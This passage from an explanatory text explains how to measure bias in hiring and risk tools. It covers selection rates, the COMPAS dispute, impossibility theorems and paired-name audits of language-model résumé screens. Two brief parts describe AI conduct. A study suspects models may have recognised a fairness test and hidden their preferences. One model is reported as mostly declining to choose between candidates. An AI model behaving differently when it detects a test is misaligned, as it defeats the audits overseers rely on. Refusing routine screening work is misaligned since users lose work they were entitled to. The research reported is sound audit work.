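All these measures depend on whom the company counts as an applicant. Under the federal guidelines, someone who withdraws is no longer an applicant. If 500 of B's rejected applicants had instead given up halfway through a long online form, B's selection rate would be 28% and the ratio 0.93, although the same people would be on the shortlist. A recruitment drive can have the opposite effect. If the company attracts 1,000 extra applicants from B and shortlists 50 of them, B has more people on the shortlist but a selection rate of 15.7%, and the ratio falls to 0.52. Under the guidelines, an employer may have to justify requirements that discourage one group from applying, and there is an exception for unusual applicant pools that result from special recruiting.

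When applicant records are missing or misleading, courts compare the people hired with the people the employer could have hired. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a district near St. Louis where 3.7% of newly hired teachers were Black. In the surrounding county, 5.7% of teachers were Black, and the share was larger if the city was included. The size of the disparity therefore depended on the area used for comparison, and statistical tests could not determine which area was right.

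Combining results from several jobs can create a disparity or conceal one. Suppose the 5,000 applicants had applied for two jobs, one that shortlists 40% of each group and one that shortlists 20% of each. If 1,500 people from A and 100 from B applied for the first job and everyone else applied for the second, the system would still shortlist 900 people from A and 420 from B. The overall ratio would be 0.70, even though the ratio for each job would be 1.

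In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in real data. They obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by models from one company, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90 that would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The researchers then counted the individual positions with a ratio below 0.8 and a z statistic of at least 1.96. After a correction for the number of tests, the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which had received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. The true share may be higher, because most applicants had not reported their race.

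US guidelines apply to each job separately, so an employer cannot tell from a supplier's combined ratio alone whether a model meets them for a particular job. The result is more troubling because pymetrics says that it tries to remove bias from each model. A model that passes on the data used to build it can still fail on the people who apply.

### Combined groups and repeated tests

Selection rates calculated separately by race and by sex can also hide disparities for people in a particular combination of the two. Suppose half of each group in the hiring example are women, and the company shortlists 450 of A's 1,500 men, 450 of A's 1,500 women, 280 of B's 1,000 men and 140 of B's 1,000 women. The overall selection rate for women is 0.81 times the rate for men, just above the 0.8 threshold. The rate for B's men is 0.93 times the rate for A's applicants overall. But the rate for B's women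 is 14%, less than half that of A's women, so they account for nearly all of the gap between A and B.

Comparing outcomes separately by race and by sex can miss a disparity that affects a subgroup defined by both. If 1,000 people apply from each of four groups, and an employer shortlists 28% of white men, 32% of white women, 32% of Black men and 20% of Black women, the ratio is 0.87 by race and 0.87 by sex. The ratio for Black women, compared with the groups shortlisted at the highest rate, is 0.63. The EEOC does not require employers to compare subgroups because it considers adverse impact on a subgroup unlikely when there is none by race or sex. The example shows that such an impact is possible, and the British face search that produced far more false matches for Black women than for Black men suggests that subgroup disparities occur in practice.

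Testing more groups produces more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real disparities, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64%. Bommasani and colleagues controlled for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The correction reduced the share of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. They note that the uncorrected figure may be just as relevant to an enforcement agency deciding whom to investigate.

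A ratio that doesn't account for sampling error is easy to over-read. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of language-model agents, found one ratio below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 among 34 results. That ratio came from 24 invented applicant profiles, and *AgentFairBench* warns that the rule "takes no view on sampling error". Developers should therefore decide in advance which combined groups to test, and collect more data when a small group produces a surprising result.

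### When the system makes mistakes

Selection rates don't show whether the screen picked the right people. Suppose experts assessed all 5,000 applicants and judged 1,200 from A and 560 from B qualified. (Employers seldom have this information about people they reject.) The screen shortlisted 720 of A's qualified applicants and 336 of B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,000 | 2,000 |
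| Qualified | 1,200 | 560 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 720 | 336 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 180 | 84 |
| Base rate (qualified / applicants) | 40% | 28% |
| Selection rate (shortlisted / applicants) | 30% | 21% |
| Precision (qualified and shortlisted / shortlisted) | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate (qualified and shortlisted / qualified) | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate (unqualified and shortlisted / unqualified) | 10% | 5.8% |

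The screen gives equal results for both groups on two of these measures. In both groups, 80% of shortlisted applicants are qualified, and a qualified applicant has a 60% chance of being shortlisted. But an unqualified applicant from A is nearly twice as likely to be shortlisted as one from B, and the selection rates still differ widely.

A group's selection rate equals its base rate times its true positive rate, divided by its precision. When precision and the true positive rate are the same for both groups, the adverse impact ratio is the ratio of the base rates, here 28/40, or 0.70. A screen that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would have the same ratio.

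Calibration is the counterpart of precision for scores. A score is calibrated if, in each group, 70% of the people who score 70% turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other score. Calibrated scores can still produce unequal precision across groups once someone sets a threshold. For example, say everyone above the threshold scores either 90% or 60%. If half of group A's shortlist scored 90%, its precision is 75%. If only a quarter of group B's shortlist scored 90%, its precision is 67.5%. Group B's precision is lower because more of its shortlist scored close to the threshold, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

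### The COMPAS dispute

Calibration was already an accepted standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing when people began to argue over whether COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, should be judged by calibration or by error rates. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had reoffended within two years. They counted scores above 4 on a 1-to-10 scale as high risk. Chouldechova's analysis of the same data covers 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool rated about 45% of Black defendants as high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

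Critics replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. One group of researchers showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, showed that precision was also about equal for the two groups. Others objected that a threshold of 4 was too low and suggested 7.

Chouldechova found that both sides' figures were right. The scores were approximately calibrated, and precision was about equal at thresholds of 4 and above. The gap in false positive rates persisted at a threshold of 7 and among defendants with no previous offences. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of previous offences and seriousness of the charge, the odds that a defendant who did not reoffend would have a high-risk score were 1.72 times higher for Black defendants, down from 2.6 times before adjustment.

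### Why the measures conflict

The explanation is a formula that links the false positive rate (FPR), the true positive rate (TPR), precision and the base rate p. It takes three steps to derive, starting with a group of N people:

1. The number of true positives is TPR × p × N.
2. Precision is the share of positive decisions that are right, so there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives for every true positive.
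3. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the (1 − p) × N people who are truly negative.

Putting these together gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

The false positive rate is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 10%, for group A and 0.389 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 5.8%, for group B. Only the first factor differs, and the screen cannot change it. Chouldechova showed that if two groups have different base rates and equal precision, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal unless the system makes no false positives. In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, by the measure in the data. With equal precision, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, however the tool works.

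Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result about scores, without using a threshold. They show that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is calibration within each group. The other two, which they call balance, require that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups and that the same holds for truly negative people.

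The core of the proof is short. Let y be the average score of qualified applicants and x the average score of unqualified ones. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

Balance requires x and y to be the same for A and B, which makes the left side the same for both. But the right side is 0.667 for A and 0.389 for B. The equation can hold for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means prediction is perfect.

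When groups have the same base rate, a score that assigned that rate to every person would satisfy all three conditions but be useless, so passing these tests does not make a system good.

### Is fairness therefore impossible?

Some people have drawn the conclusion that no fair system can exist. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. A fair system's predictions mean the same thing for every group, so it has calibrated scores or equal precision.
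2. A fair system is equally likely to be wrong about people with the same true outcome in every group, so it has balanced scores or equal true and false positive rates.
3. Base rates differ between groups.
4. No real system predicts perfectly, and any useful one makes some false positives.
5. If premises 3 and 4 are true, no system can meet both requirements.
6. So no real system is fair.

The argument is valid, and the mathematics establishes premise 5. Premise 4 can safely be assumed for any prediction about human behaviour. Only the two requirements and the claim about base rates are therefore open to dispute. Replacing the software with people would not help, because Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to human decision-makers.

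One reply is that fairness needs only approximate equality. If the hiring company shortlisted 28 more people from B, all of them unqualified, B's precision would be 75% and its false positive rate 7.8%, both within a few points of A's. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that approximate versions of their conditions also require approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but this limit is strict only when the tolerance is very small. Chouldechova shows that allowing precision to differ between Black and white defendants by even a few percentage points makes a wide range of error rates possible. By the formula, equalizing error rates on COMPAS while keeping precision at 59% for white defendants would require a precision of about 70% for Black defendants. Approximate equality therefore works well when base rates differ by two points but poorly when they differ by thirty.

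Another reply is that the base rates may be inaccurate, because recorded offences are an unreliable measure of reoffending. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so part of the measured gap in base rates may reflect whom the police catch rather than who reoffends.

Suppose the label "qualified" in the hiring example came from biased assessors who recognised only 560 of the 800 people in B who could do the job. B's true base rate is then 40%, the same as A's, so equal treatment is mathematically possible. If the screen shortlists the 240 overlooked people at the same rate as others marked unqualified, it picks 14 of them. The true positive rates looked equal in the original table because of the assessors' mistakes, but the real rate for B is 350 out of 800, or 44%, compared with 60% for A.

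Black and colleagues describe a lender whose method has the same weakness. The lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the historical rates, and considers the model low risk if it does not widen the gap between groups. This rough test of calibration assumes that the historical rates were sound. But doubts about labels do not defeat the argument in general. Better labels may show that two groups have the same base rate, or they may confirm that the rates differ, in which case the theorem still applies.

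The most persuasive reply is that the two requirements are not equally important in every decision. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and she measures unfairness by what happens to people. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average extra punishment for Black defendants who would not have reoffended, compared with white defendants who would not have either, is that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With a 12-month addition and rates of 45% and 23%, the difference is about 2.6 months, even if the label is equally precise for both groups.

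She considers three ways to adjust such a tool. Keeping precision equal while equalising false positive rates would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Keeping precision equal while equalising false negative rates leaves false positive rates unequal. Giving up equal precision allows both error rates to be equal, and she suggests that this may be the best choice in some cases. The drawback is that a high-risk label would then be stronger evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat people with the same label differently by race.

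So premises 1 and 2 describe desirable properties, but a system that lacks one of them is not necessarily unfair. The theorems do rule out a developer's claim that a system is fair by every measure when base rates differ.

### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure should start with the mistake that does the most harm and the people it harms. The same label can call for different measures depending on how it is used. If a high-risk score leads to a longer sentence, a false positive harms the person who receives it. Some probation services instead intend the score to lead to help with housing or addiction, in which case the people harmed are those the tool misses.

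| Decision | Most harmful mistake | Measure to compare first |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting for a job | Rejecting a qualified applicant | True positive rate |
| Flagging welfare claims for investigation | Investigating an honest claimant | False positive rate |
| Offering extra medical care | Missing a patient who needs it | True positive rate, with illness as the label |
| Giving a judge or doctor a risk score | A score that means different things for different groups | Calibration |

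Some decisions need two measures. A lender can harm applicants by refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid it or by lending to someone who will default and lose a home, so it should compare both true positive rates and precision across groups.

The choice of measure also depends on how accurate the label is. Error rates and calibration are both calculated against the label, so they can mislead when it is less accurate for one group. Selection rates don't require a label, which makes them useful when the outcome is unknown or in doubt. US employment law also starts from selection rates, so an employer there has to calculate them whatever else it measures. Equal selection rates are harder to defend as a goal when the difference in base rates is real. In the hiring example, equal rates would mean shortlisting 600 people from group B, 40 more than are qualified.

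It is best to choose the measure and the size of gap that will prompt action before seeing the results. With half a dozen measures and several groups, a developer who looks at all the results first can nearly always find a comparison that the system passes.

For the hiring screen, the main harm is rejecting qualified people, and the true positive rates are equal. Making the false positive rates equal as well would add 60 unqualified people from B to the shortlist, which would raise the adverse impact ratio to exactly 0.80 without helping any qualified applicant. The company would do better to check whether the assessors were right about who was qualified, because the equal true positive rates depend on those judgments. Its legal defence depends on them too, since the gap between its selection rates is far too large to be chance and it would have to show that the screen is related to the job.

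## Testing language models with paired applications

A paired test submits the same application to a language model twice, changing only a cue such as the name. Developers can run this test before using the model on real applicants, whereas the hiring screen in the previous section had already been used on 5,000 people. If the answers differ in the same direction over many pairs, the cue is responsible, because it is the only difference between the applications.

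Researchers used the method on human employers long before language models existed. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers, randomly giving each résumé a typically white or African American name. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African American names needed to send about 15.

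For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, submitting four pairs of applications for each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

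### What a name test can and cannot show

Kline and colleagues describe their experiment as a measure of disparate treatment, because an employer that contacts only one of two otherwise identical applicants has responded to perceived race. Disparate impact usually arises from real differences between people's files, which a paired test deliberately removes. A system can therefore pass a paired test and still have a severe disparate impact.

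Suppose a language model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women and rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. That rule excludes 10% of the men and 40% of the women, many of whom were caring for children. The model accepts half of the remaining applicants in each group, so the selection rates are 45% for men and 30% for women, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67. Swapping the names on the applications would not change any of the model's decisions, because it applies the same rule to men and women.

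A model can also penalize Black names while selecting both groups at the same rate. Suppose it accepts 40% of white applicants, and the Black applicants for the same job are more experienced, so that it would accept 50% of them if it ignored names. If it marks down Black names enough to reject a fifth of the Black applicants it would otherwise accept, it accepts 40% of each group. The ratio of selection rates is then 1, but a paired test would reveal the penalty.

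*PopResume* (2026) instead uses résumés that represent the population and do not state the applicant's race or sex. Because qualifications in these résumés vary between groups, researchers can look for disparities that arise from qualifications as well as from proxies for race or sex.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the field experiment by Kline and colleagues to fourteen language models from eight providers. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their first and last names. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and decide, yes or no, whether each candidate should get a phone screen. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs.

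GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, was the oldest model in the study and the only one that significantly favoured white names. Its gap was 2.12 percentage points, almost the same as the headline gap in the field experiment. The model accepted 91% of applications, so the rejection rates are more informative than the selection rates. It rejected applications with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

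To check whether chance could explain the gap, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both candidates got the same answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo, this leaves 1,396 pairs, or 5.8% of the total. Only the white name got a yes in 953 of them (b in the formula), and only the Black name did in 443 (c). If names made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, like tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

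χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

A value above 3.84, the square of the 1.96 cutoff for the z statistic, is significant. The same counts give a gap of 510 divided by 24,024, or 2.12%.

The table gives the results for all fourteen models. Positive gaps favour white names or men, and negative gaps favour Black names or women.

| Model | Pairs where only the white name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
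|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
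| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |

The thirteen later models, all from 2024 or after, had either no clear race gap or a gap in favour of Black names. Seven of these gaps remain significant after a correction for testing fourteen models, but those of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast do not.

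Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and have since moved some models towards neutrality. Their results fit this explanation, but their evidence about 2023 comes from one model. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises several earlier audits that provide some support. One found that models gave the least favourable advice about people with names associated with Black women. Another found that hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, although the result varied with the wording of the prompt.

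Most of the race gaps are small, and none comes close to violating the four-fifths rule. But Claude 3 Haiku has a gender gap of 5.8 points. Since the model accepted a quarter of applications overall, it accepted about 22% of men and 28% of women with identical qualifications. The adverse impact ratio is about 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

A model with a gap near zero can still be very inconsistent. GPT-oss-120b had no significant race gap, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs. Because it accepted only 13% of applications, these were about six in ten of the pairs in which at least one candidate was accepted. Some of this may be randomness, which can persist even when a model is set to give its most likely answer, but in either case the outcome depended on something other than qualifications. The same model accepted 45% of applications in the gender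 test, which used the same kind of candidates and jobs, so its answers were far more sensitive to some other aspect of the setup than to race.

### How to read a null result

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tests whether the format of the question determines which group a model favours. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests, mostly about job applications, credit files and emergency patients, to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models gave a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a ranking of four candidates with ties allowed.

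The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white ones, and women's names with men's. Across three subject areas and three formats, this made 36 planned comparisons. None showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

A null result can mean that there is no gap or that the test was too weak to find one. To find out how sensitive their analysis was, the researchers added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether the analysis could recover them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not distinguish that disparity from zero.

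Vohra and Ravikiran also used equivalence tests, in which the researcher chooses the smallest gap that would matter, called the margin, and checks whether the data rule out a gap that large. They took margins of 0.090 points on the rating scale and 0.067 places in a ranking from the charity study. They could rule out a gap of that size if the 90% confidence interval lay entirely within the margin in both directions.

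In the hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones, and the interval reached 0.084, just inside the margin. The first batch of hiring rankings was too small, and its interval reached 0.174 places. After the researchers added 12,000 candidate slots, the interval reached only 0.052. The ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

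This result conflicts less with Gao and colleagues' than it first appears to. The small advantage for Black names in hiring ratings points in the same direction, and would have been significant without the correction for multiple tests. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic job applications, each tested with 40 different names. A name can change a yes-or-no answer only if the application is close to the model's threshold, and few of the 12 may have been. Gao and colleagues tested many more jobs and candidates, so small preferences had more chances to show up in their results.

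The order in which candidates were listed mattered about as much as their race or sex. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. In standardised units, this was nearly twice the largest group effect, although the data were too noisy to establish which was larger.

### Whether models recognise the test

The models tied all four candidates in every ranking where the applications were identical except for names that signalled different races. They also tied every set of candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models may have recognised a fairness test and hidden their preferences, or they may have ranked the candidates equally because their applications were otherwise identical. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the models' responses also described the hobby comparisons as fairness tests.

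To make the purpose of the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to rank candidates whose applications differed in quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position. They then showed the models the earlier requests and asked what each had been for.

| Ranking | Called a fairness test when choosing from a list | Called a fairness test in the model's own words |
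|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, names from one group only | 74% | 5% |

The last row contains no group comparison, so the 74% must be false alarms. Offering "fairness test" as an option evidently suggests the answer to the models. Their own words are a better guide, and these indicate that varying the applications conceals the test well. This makes varied applications more useful, because a model's behaviour in an obvious test may not predict how it ranks real people.

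### Dialect and other cues

Names are an easy cue for developers to check, so a model may do well on names and badly on other cues. The strongest evidence for this concerns dialect. Sociolinguists have long studied prejudice by playing listeners recordings in different dialects and asking what they think of the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method to language models in 2024, using text in African American English and standard American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when the prompt mentioned race, but judged people negatively when only dialect implied their race.

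*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar contrast in 19 models from nine organisations. In one experiment, Törnberg put different names into short biographies and asked the models yes-or-no questions about the person. Every model was more likely to call someone with a Black name hireable, by 3 percentage points on average. In another, he wrote short introductions with the same content in both dialects. Every model was less likely to call the writer of the African American version hireable, by 30 percentage points on average. A developer who tested only names would conclude that these models slightly favour Black applicants.

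An employer's preference for formal writing may partly justify the gap on professional tone, which was the largest (77 points), because tone is partly a matter of convention. It is a less convincing justification for the gap on intelligence, where 16 of the 19 models rated the dialect speakers lower even though the introductions said the same things. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Törnberg used only 15 introductions and added dialect features systematically, so real cover letters might produce a smaller effect.

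Dialect tests come closer than name tests to measuring disparate impact, because dialect is a proxy that appears in real applicants' writing. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that language models could infer applicants' ethnic and cultural background from résumés without names, but cautions that this does not show an effect on hiring decisions.

Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size was 52% larger when the model saw both tweets together. Telling the models which dialect each tweet used often widened the gap, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that mentioning race improved the models' answers. Employers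 use models to compare candidates, so testing one application at a time could understate the bias, although this study used tweets rather than job applications.

### Why the audits disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 on identical résumés with different names or pronouns. The models were more likely to hire women and rated them as more qualified, but most offered them lower pay. For most of the models, the direction of the bias therefore depended on whether the researchers asked about hiring or pay.

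In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five older models to estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. All five models, in both roles, gave higher estimates for the men's versions, by 1% to 3%. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

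The men's and women's versions differed in stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman, as well as in name, title and pronouns. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, Keita and colleagues swapped these descriptions between the sexes. The masculine descriptions raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's name, title and pronouns did so in only four. For GPT-4o-mini, the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect in either role. This helps explain how the same model could estimate higher salaries for the men's versions here and favour women for phone screens in Gao and colleagues' study.

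Multiple-choice benchmarks can give yet another result. The best known, BBQ (the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), describes a short scene with people from two groups and asks, for instance, which of them committed a crime. Often the scene doesn't include enough information to tell, and a model then does well by answering that the answer is unknown. An employer who wants a shortlist needs the model to choose, so a good score is weak evidence of whom it would pick. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues in which bias was negligible in benchmark answers but pronounced in advice on salary negotiations.

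### Whether scores track qualifications

A model that accepted applicants by tossing a coin would show no group gap in a large paired test but would be useless for hiring. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether models could identify the stronger candidate. The researchers used language models to write a résumé that met a real job's requirements, then made other versions by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones, so they knew which candidate in each pair was stronger.

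When the candidates differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one about 90% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B did so no more than half the time, mostly because it declined to choose. Gao and colleagues found no significant race gap in the same Llama model, so a model can appear fair and still be poor at selecting applicants. Castleman and colleagues also forced the models to choose between equally qualified candidates. The models selected white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

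Asking a model for a score can reveal differences in how it treats applications that a yes-or-no question misses. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for jobs in India. When they removed three required qualifications from an application for a software job, one model lowered its average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100 but still shortlisted the candidate every time. A test that only asks whether to shortlist a candidate could therefore also miss a substantial penalty for an applicant's name.

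Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference in scores between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames, but individual scores could differ widely. One model gave Pooja Nadar a score of 55 and Pooja Duraisamy, an otherwise identical candidate, a 78. Such cases show how much a name can affect a single score, but they are not evidence of bias against a group, because the researchers picked them out afterwards and some went in the other direction.

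### Designing a sound test

Suppose a developer is about to release a system that reads a résumé and cover letter, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and advances anyone who scores above 70. The developer should test the whole system, with the instructions, file conversion and threshold that employers will use, because a result for the underlying model alone may not hold for the whole system.

The test should compare scores as well as pass rates, because a five-point penalty matters to someone who would otherwise have scored 73. If employers can also ask for a ranking, the developer should test the rankings too, presenting each set of candidates in several orders. The direction of the order effect is hard to predict. Vohra and Ravikiran found an advantage for candidates listed first, whereas the models Roy and colleagues tested were more likely to choose the stronger résumé when it came last.

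The applications should look like real ones, with full-length résumés of varied quality and real job advertisements. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. With that context, interview rates favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. This is four times the largest race gap that Gao and colleagues found in a test that used short profiles and one-word answers.

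The developer should use many names for each group, since a single name may also suggest a social class or an age. Other tests should change pronouns, memberships or the dialect of the cover letter. The developer can change one cue at a time to identify the cause of a gap, and several together to estimate how large the gap may be for a real applicant.

Three controls make the results easier to interpret:

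- Submit the same application twice, to see how often the answer changes for no reason.
- Compare two names from the same group, to see how often the analysis reports a gap when there is none.
- Subtract a few points from one group's scores before analysing them, to check that the analysis can find a gap of that size.

A paired test also needs enough pairs. If 6% of pairs receive different answers, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, a test of 200 pairs yields only about 12 informative pairs. The result would be significant under McNemar's test only if those 12 split at least 10 to 2, a gap of four percentage points. None of the race gaps in Gao and colleagues' study was that large. Detecting a one-point gap with 80% probability would take about 4,700 pairs.

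Finally, the developer should check that each group's names appear on the same applications. In an extra test of different wordings, Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule happened to put Black names on weaker applications, which produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 rating points. The penalty almost disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

Even a well-designed paired test would miss the rule against career gaps, because a man and a woman with the same résumé would get the same result under it. To find that kind of disparity, the developer has to compare selection rates between groups of real applicants, which requires knowing each applicant's group.

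## Obtaining the demographic data that testing needs

Many organisations can't compare outcomes between groups because they don't know which group each person belongs to, and the law stops some of them from requiring people to tell them. For example, US credit card companies and car lenders may not discriminate by race, but they can only ask applicants to volunteer their race, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

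Collecting the data also creates risks, which are greatest for the people the tests are supposed to protect. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes LinkedIn's system for measuring racial disparities, which tries to keep outsiders from identifying individuals from published totals and to keep a company from later using the records to discriminate.

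The US government has recently given more weight to the risk that demographic data will be misused. On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted to stop requiring large employers to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had used the data to decide whom to hire and promote, sometimes at the expense of white people and men. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination". The reports covered employees, not applicants, so an employer testing a hiring model needed its own data even before the vote.

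### Asking people

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. Osoba and colleagues judged this sample too sparse and too self-selected for general use. Statistical corrections identified the direction of bias correctly but did not reliably estimate its size.

A low response rate distorts test results most when the decision to answer depends on the outcome. The hiring screen shortlisted 900 of 3,000 applicants from group A and 420 of 2,000 from group B, an adverse impact ratio of 0.70. Suppose the company surveys applicants after telling them the result. In both groups, 60% of shortlisted people answer, but only 30% of A's rejected applicants and 15% of B's do. The respondents are 540 shortlisted and 630 rejected people from A, and 252 shortlisted and 237 rejected people from B. Among respondents, the selection rates are 46% for A and 52% for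 B, so the screen seems to favour B.

The company can avoid this problem by asking when people apply, before anyone knows the outcome. It can also check whether the screen shortlists people who decline to answer as often as people who answer. It should keep the answers from anyone who makes decisions, much as lenders keep demographic data from the people who build their models.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

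When people haven't stated their race, US organisations often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and places. The federal consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car lender. As part of a settlement with the government, Meta adopted it to reduce racial bias in ad delivery, according to *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023).

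For a person with surname s who lives in place g, the formula is

P(group | s, g) = P(group | s) × P(g | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose there are only two groups, and a neighbourhood holds four times as large a share of all B as of all A. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Look up the surname. Of the people who have it, 60% belong to A and 40% to B.
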